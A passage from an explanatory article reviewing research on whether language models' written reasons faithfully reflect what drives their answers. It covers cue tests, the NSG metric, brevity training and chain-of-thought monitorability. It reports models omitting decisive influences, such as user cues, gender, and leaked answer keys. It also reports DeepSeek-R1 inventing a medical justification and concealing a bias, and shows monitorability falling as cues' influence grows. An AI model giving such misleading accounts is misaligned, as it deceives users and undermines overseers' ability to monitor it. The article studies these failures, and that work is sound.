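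NSG = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose that reading the reasons raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80. The gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. An NSG of 1 would mean that every prediction was correct after the observer read the reasons, 0 that accuracy didn't change, and a negative value that it fell.

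Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs came from tables of real data. For example, one question might ask the model to predict whether a patient has heart disease, and the related question would ask the same about a patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. Each question had two possible answers. Five models served as observers.

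The explanations helped for all 18 models, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, the observers' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the lowest NSG. Beyond a modest level of ability, larger models didn't consistently have higher NSGs.

Some of this gain has little to do with self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. The explanations seem to reflect some self-knowledge, but a capable model from another family can supply most of the information the observer needs.

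The NSG also depends on the observer. Without an explanation, all five observers predicted that the model would change its answer more often than it did, and the explanations corrected part of this error. Qwen3-32B, the weakest observer, gained 11.9 points of accuracy from the explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, gained 4.8. Their average accuracies give NSGs of about 34% and 23%. NSGs from studies with different observers therefore can't be compared directly.

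Opinion questions may be the hardest case. The average NSG was 6.0% on a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. All four Gemma 3 models had negative scores on the dilemmas, meaning observers did better without the models' explanations. A question about a riverside road is less dramatic, but it is also about what should happen rather than what is true.

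### How both results can be right

*Lie to Me* finds that models often leave out what changed their answer, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that their explanations help predict what they will do. These findings are compatible because an explanation can predict most of a model's choices and still omit the factor that changed one of them.

Suppose an observer has to predict a model's answers to 100 variations of the riverside question. In 90 of them, the answer depends on when people walk there. In the other 10, the prompt includes a remark about the user, and the remark determines the answer. Without a reason, the observer gets 70 right. The model's reason mentions only the walkers, and with it the observer gets all of the first 90 right and all of the other 10 wrong. The NSG is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67, much higher than any of the 18 models achieved. In a cue test on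 the other 10, the rate of acknowledgment would be zero.

The cue test selects cases in which something unusual changed the answer, while NSG averages over ordinary ones. Even in Young's experiment, the model moved to the suggested answer and Claude Sonnet 4 found no acknowledgment of the hint in only 3,115 cases, about 10% of all runs with a text hint.

The study by Mayne and colleagues contains similar omissions. The explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It continued, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The pedestrians' gender seems to have made the difference in at least one of these choices, even though gender is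 irrelevant under the principle GPT-5.2 cited.

Mayne and colleagues also prefer their own test because they expect cue tests to become less informative as better models stop following cues, whereas a model should always respond to a relevant change in a patient's data. That may prove right for the strongest models, but the cues in *Lie to Me* still worked often enough to study, changing 20% to 45% of the answers depending on the model.

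### Is silence about a cue unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test doesn't distinguish an unfaithful reason from an incomplete one. Many influences act on a model's answer at once, and a few sentences can't list them all. A person who says she took a job for the salary may not mention the short commute, but few people would call her reason false.

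They ran the cue test on three small models and, as usual, it counted at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that had failed. Replacing it with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60%. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it didn't mention the cue.

Their second argument uses repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the cue only because space is short, some of its other replies should mention it. They sampled 128 replies to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* replies would mention the cue. When the cue was a hint from a professor, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two models.

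This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A person who reads a single reply would still see no mention of the cue nine times out of ten. The results for other cues also weaken the objection as a general defence. When the cue was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava themselves say that real unfaithfulness would look like this, with the cue still unmentioned after many attempts.

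A final experiment found that reasoning can carry part of the cue's influence to the answer even when it doesn't mention the cue. The professor's hint might lead a model to write an argument for B, and that argument might then lead it to choose B. The argument would be a real cause of the answer, but the reader wouldn't know why the model argued for B and would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

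Leaving out a cue that changed the model's choice misleads a researcher who wants to know why the model chose that option over the others, whether we call the written reason incomplete or unfaithful. The omission does little harm if the reason is meant to show which arguments the model found for the option.

The two groups disagree less in practice than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove reasoning unfaithful, but they don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. They were replying to an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues. Barez and Wu's group want researchers to verify written reasoning before relying on it as an explanation, but would keep using it for communication and monitoring. The evaluation organisation METR takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite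 “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It considers complete faithfulness a very demanding standard, and asks instead whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model.

### Testing the riverside reply

The cue test is the easiest of the three to run on the riverside question, because it requires only a second version of the prompt. The researcher adds one line before the question: "I cycle along the river most days." The line contains no request, but a model that tends to please its user may be more likely to choose closing the road to cars.

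Exam studies can compare single answers, but a survey usually samples at random, so an answer might have changed anyway. It is better to compare many replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 replies choose one of the two closures without the line, and 500 of 1,000 do with it. The line then accounts for at least 200 of those 500 choices. Nobody can tell which 200, but if only 50 of the 500 reasons mention that the user cycles, then in at least 150 replies the line changed the answer and the reason doesn't mention cycling.

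The count depends on what the researcher accepts as a mention:

| Reason given for a closure | Mentions cyclists? | Mentions the user? |
|---|---|---|
| "Car-free weekends would give families more space and cut noise by the cafés." | No | No |
| "Car-free weekends would be safer for walkers and cyclists, who now share the road with traffic." | Yes | No |
| "You cycle here most days, so a closure would suit you, and walkers would benefit too." | Yes | Yes |

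The second reason is difficult because the line about the user may have put cyclists into the argument, an indirect influence of the kind Zaman and Srivastava describe, but models sometimes bring up cyclists without that line. The researcher can count how often this happens in the 1,000 replies without the line, and treat only the increase over that count as a possible effect of the line. If the researcher reports both a strict count (replies that mention the user) and a loose one (replies that mention any cyclist), they don't have to settle the definition in advance.

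A third set of replies, with a line such as "I play the piano most days", would show whether any personal remark shifts the answers. If the piano remark changes as many answers as the cycling remark, the model isn't responding to cycling itself, and omitting cycling doesn't make its reasons inaccurate.

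## Whether a shorter reason is a less faithful one

A 200-character limit leaves room for about 35 English words, enough for one or two considerations. A model that weighed six must leave most of them out. Whether that makes the reason less faithful depends on which ones are missing.

### Fair and misleading omissions

Suppose the riverside prompt adds some background: most walkers come in summer, the cafés want a closure, the traffic is noisy, and ambulances need the road in winter because the hill route ices over. Two models choose "Close it on summer weekends only" and give the same reason:

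```text
Walkers crowd the riverside in summer and few come in winter, so a seasonal closure brings most of the benefit.
```

A researcher then changes one background fact at a time. Model A switches to "Close it every weekend" only if walkers also come in winter. Its reason leaves out the cafés, the noise and the ambulances but includes the factor that decided its choice, so it is incomplete but faithful. Model B switches only if the ambulances no longer need the road, and its reason leaves out that deciding factor.

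A reader can't tell from the reason which model wrote it. The 200-character limit doesn't explain why model B left out the ambulances, since the reason has 111 characters and adding "Ambulances also need the road in winter." would bring it to 152. A limit of this size forces a model to leave something out, but seldom the most important thing, unless the choice depended on many small considerations at once.

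A reason can be short for several causes, which studies of brevity don't always separate:

| Why the reason is short | What gets shorter | Can brevity change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers trained the model to be brief | Usually the whole chain of thought | Yes, and training may also change how the model answers in general |
| The prompt asks for brevity | The written reason | Yes, if the reason comes first |
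| The field summarises hidden reasoning | Only the text the researcher sees | Probably little, since the model may already have chosen |

### Asking for a concise reason

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested the effect of a length instruction. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. They asked for a "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanation, or gave no length instruction.

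In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a description of a man sweeping the ground near a building implies that he is outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle whether he is. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave 93.8% to "yes, it follows". Its explanation was one sentence about sweeping the ground and didn't mention the new word.

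Asking for concise explanations lowered two rates together: how often the explanations mentioned words that changed the answer, and how often they mentioned words that didn't. Siegel and colleagues combine the two into a correlation. If T is the share of decisive words that the explanations mention, F the share of irrelevant words they mention, and k the number of decisive words per irrelevant one, then

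correlation = √k × (T − F) / √((Tk + F) × ((1 − T)k + 1 − F))

By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B looked more faithful when it was concise. Siegel and colleagues trace this to how rarely the inserted words mattered. On one of their three sets of questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed this model's answer, so the score punishes irrelevant mentions much more than missing ones. An invented example with 1,000 insertions shows the effect:

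| | Concise | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the 10 words that changed the answer | 5 | 9 |
| Mentions of the 990 words that didn't | 99 | 495 |
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.08 |

In both columns, the mention rate is 40 percentage points higher for decisive words than for irrelevant ones. If half of all insertions had changed the answer, both correlations would be 0.44. Concise explanations mention both kinds of word less often, so their higher score doesn't mean that they reveal more.

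Which error is worse depends on the purpose. Someone checking for hidden influences wants the comprehensive explanation, because it includes nine of the ten, while a reader who wants to know the main consideration may prefer the concise one.

Larger models generally mentioned more of the decisive words for a given number of irrelevant ones. Choosing a larger model might therefore help more than raising the limit, though the study doesn't compare the two directly.

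The results apply only loosely to the riverside reply. "Concise" doesn't specify a number of characters, and the scoring accepts only the inserted word or a form of it, so a synonym counts as an omission. A random adjective is also an odd thing to explain. People usually want to know about influences such as walkers or ambulances, which a model can describe in many different words.

### Training a model to reason briefly

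The most detailed evidence on training comes from Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, three small open models that reason before they answer, to use fewer tokens. They used three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed length during training and rewards the model only if the part that remains gives the correct answer. Responses that are already short enough feel no further pressure.
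- L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 512 tokens". It rewards correct answers and subtracts a penalty for each token above or below the target.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem and favours the shorter ones.

The length part of the GLP reward for a correct response is

length reward = 0.5 − (its length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

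If three correct responses have 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, they get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short, because the model could otherwise increase its reward by giving short wrong answers.

The models were trained on 2,223 competition maths problems. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested them on other tasks, running L1 with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. This made five settings for each model and 15 in total.

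They measured faithfulness with NSG, the share of the possible improvement that an observer gains from reading the model's reasoning. The questions came from the seven datasets that Mayne and colleagues used, and three other models served as observers. The table shows NSG in per cent.

| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6* | 29.0 | 38.5* |
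| GLP | 33.1* | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6* | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

\* Not significantly lower than before training.

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The worst losses were on Olmo3-7B, where L1 shortened the reasoning by around 70% and cut NSG from 38.4% to about 21%. But when GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune removed 42% of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and 29% of Olmo3-7B's without lowering NSG for either model.

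The L1 rows are also relevant to asking for brevity, because the budget is a number in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three budgets gave the highest NSG and the largest gave the lowest. For Olmo3-7B, NSG was about 17 points below its starting value at every budget. This suggests that the training itself did most of the harm, not the number of tokens the model could use on a given question.

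### When the answers become less consistent

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that inconsistent answers caused most of the loss. If a model returns "Keep it open" in 60% of its replies to the same prompt, an observer who always predicts that answer is right 60% of the time, and a reason written for a related question cannot improve on that. Inconsistency therefore limits how high NSG can be.

They found this ceiling by sampling each model's answer to every related question ten times. On Olmo3-7B, the ceiling dropped from 73.0% to as low as 47.1%. The lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where NSG fell. Across all 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only 0.46 with changes in reasoning length.

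The 0.87 correlation is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because consistency limits NSG by definition, which builds in some correlation, and the 15 settings come from only three original models. Comparisons between individual settings are easier to interpret. With GLP, Qwen3-8B used about 350 tokens of reasoning and its NSG rose, while Olmo3-7B with the largest L1 budget wrote nearly three times as much and lost 18 points.

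The clearest case is a set of questions about whether a patient has diabetes. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. An observer who read that reasoning could easily predict the next answer, and NSG was 76.7%.

After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and NSG fell to 11.8%. The model still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its answers no longer reliably matched that reasoning.

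It's debatable whether to call this reasoning unfaithful. Glucose may still have been the most important influence on each answer, so the reasoning doesn't badly mislead a reader who wants to know what influenced the model. But it does mislead a reader who wants to predict the model's next answer, because it sounds like a rule and the model no longer follows one. A riverside researcher can easily check for this by repeating the same prompt. If the answers split 60 to 40, "few come in winter" can't explain why one reply favours the summer closure and the next doesn't.

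Training for brevity can also make a model more consistent. On questions about whether bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and NSG rose by about 20 points.

Inconsistency explains most of the drop in NSG after the training, but not most of the shortfall before it. Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 34.9% for the largest Gemma 3 model, against a ceiling of 91.0%. The model was consistent enough for observers to predict its answers much better, but its explanations lacked the information they needed to do so.

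The reasoning itself got worse in the cases closest to model B, where the related question changed the model's answer. Before training, reading the reasoning already lowered observers' accuracy on these cases by 2 to 3 points. After training, it lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

One such pair of patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for one and medium for the other. The untrained Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second. In its reasoning about the first patient, the model brought up genetic risk, set it aside and focused on glucose. With this reasoning, all three observers wrongly predicted that the model would answer no for the second patient, although they had all predicted correctly without it. They made this mistake even though the model had reasoned at full length.

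### Detecting an influence in shorter reasoning

Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a given influence on the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with a score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. A second model, the monitor, reads only the reasoning and decides whether a cue in the prompt influenced the answer. The score is

monitorability = adjusted hit rate × √(correct passes without the cue × correct passes with it)

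The adjustment is needed because some replies would have chosen the suggested answer anyway. In the earlier cycling example, the user's remark accounted for at least 200 of the 500 replies that chose a closure, or 40%. If the monitor flags 50 of the 500, or 10%, the adjusted hit rate is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If it also correctly passes 95% of the replies without the remark, and 95% of the replies with the remark that didn't choose a closure, the score is 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

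The researchers tested two kinds of influence. In one, models gave advice after seeing information about the user's views. The trained models never scored more than 0.08 below the untrained version, even though their reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still opened by summarising the user's profile, with phrases such as "Since Greg is left leaning".

The other test used medical exam questions with an added sentence that favoured a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues believe it. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but with L1's smallest budget they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

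Some of these replies left the cue out. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of its responses with the smallest L1 budget, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but used it to support a medical argument, for instance by writing that colleagues had "correctly" identified a disease. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. In the riverside reply, the model might similarly write that a closure would be safer, "as the many cyclists here know", when the user's cycling had in fact determined its answer.

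Some of the trained models also followed the medical cues more often. GLP raised the effect of one cue on Olmo3-7B's answers from 25 to 39 percentage points. So monitorability can drop while a cue's influence grows, and a researcher who only counts mentions of the cue would miss that growth.

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, how far training shortens a model's reasoning from its usual length matters more than the final length. Olmo3-7B with the smallest L1 budget wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Relative shortening correlated with the loss in score at 0.68. But the large losses all came from one method at one budget, so something particular to that setting could also be responsible.

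Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that earlier tests of length penalties gave conflicting results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that the penalties reduced it in toy tasks.

None of this work tested a reason of 200 characters. The trained models still wrote hundreds of tokens. Qwen3-8B wrote about 350 after training with GLP, about seven times what the riverside field holds. The models also wrote these tokens in a chain of thought, where a model works out its answer before replying, rather than in a field meant for a reader. A mention of the user's cycling would easily fit in the field, but these results don't show whether a model would include it.

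### Whether more reasoning helps

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became only slightly more faithful when some models were set to reason more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations were more useful to observers with high reasoning than with none, but the difference, though statistically significant, was small. Lack of space may therefore not be the main reason short explanations are unfaithful. However, the setting controls how much a model reasons before it replies, so the result doesn't show what happens when the explanation itself gets longer.

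The position of a step may matter as well as the number of steps. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one step of a model's reasoning, removed everything after it, and measured how far the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival shrank:

loss of confidence = (lead before − lead after) / size of lead before × 100

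If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative value means the model became more confident with the damaged reasoning.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on matching brackets, logic puzzles and school arithmetic. The most influential step came 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, such as step 5 of 6 in the arithmetic problems. Later steps had little or negative effect on the answer. On the logic puzzles, Gemma 2 answered 99% of questions correctly with an average loss of −52.5%, so it seems not to have needed the reasoning.

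A limit that cuts off the end of a reason may remove more than padding. These tasks have answers that the earlier steps can establish, but an opinion may depend on the last sentence, as in the 251-character reason that turned against closing the road only at the end. These results also wouldn't justify a cut as deep as one from hundreds of tokens to 50.

### Fitting hidden reasoning into a short field

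In Young's comparison, visible replies often left out a hint that the hidden reasoning mentioned. Some details suggest that this usually wasn't for lack of space.

The hidden reasoning had a median length of 4,832 tokens when both texts mentioned the hint and 4,276 when only the hidden text did. If the omissions came from the difficulty of summarising, longer reasoning should have led to more of them. The kind of hint made a much larger difference. When models followed a professor's opinion, keywords for it appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was a claim about the model's own earlier answer, they appeared only in the hidden text in 72.2% of cases. The share of hidden-only mentions also varied widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

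Young read more than 60 of the replies. Most of those that did not mention the hint consisted of a single letter, so they are weak evidence of how a model fills in a reasoning field. The replies that contained a reason are more useful. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was told that a leaked answer key favoured a wrong answer about diabetic patients with catheters. It found support for a different option in its hidden reasoning, but its visible reply defended the leaked answer with an argument about diluted urine that Young could not find in the hidden reasoning.

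In another reply, the same model wrote that "the professor's emphasis on (D) as the established answer overrides this inconsistency". A reader can learn exactly what decided the choice from this statement, which is under 90 characters long. The invented medical argument was several times longer and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes two similar cases. The researchers inserted a hostile motive into DeepSeek-R1's hidden reasoning, and the model then left Einstein out of a list. When asked to explain, it wrote in its hidden reasoning, "I can't reveal that irrational bias", and gave the user a calm justification about focusing on the 20th century. Two selected examples can't show how common this is, but a length limit didn't cause the model to omit the motive from its explanation in either case.

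A researcher can test how much the limit contributes by running the cycling prompt with limits of 200 and 1,000 characters. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 replies choose a closure under each limit, and that 50 of those 500 mention the user's cycling in their reasons under the shorter limit. If 60 mention it under the longer limit, lack of space explains few of the omissions. If 300 do, the shorter limit was preventing most of the mentions.

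Changing the length limit on the reason might also change which option the model chooses, which would complicate the comparison. To avoid this, the researcher can let the model answer with a long reason first, then ask it to shorten that reason to 200 characters. The answer stays the same, and comparing the two reasons shows which considerations the model drops.
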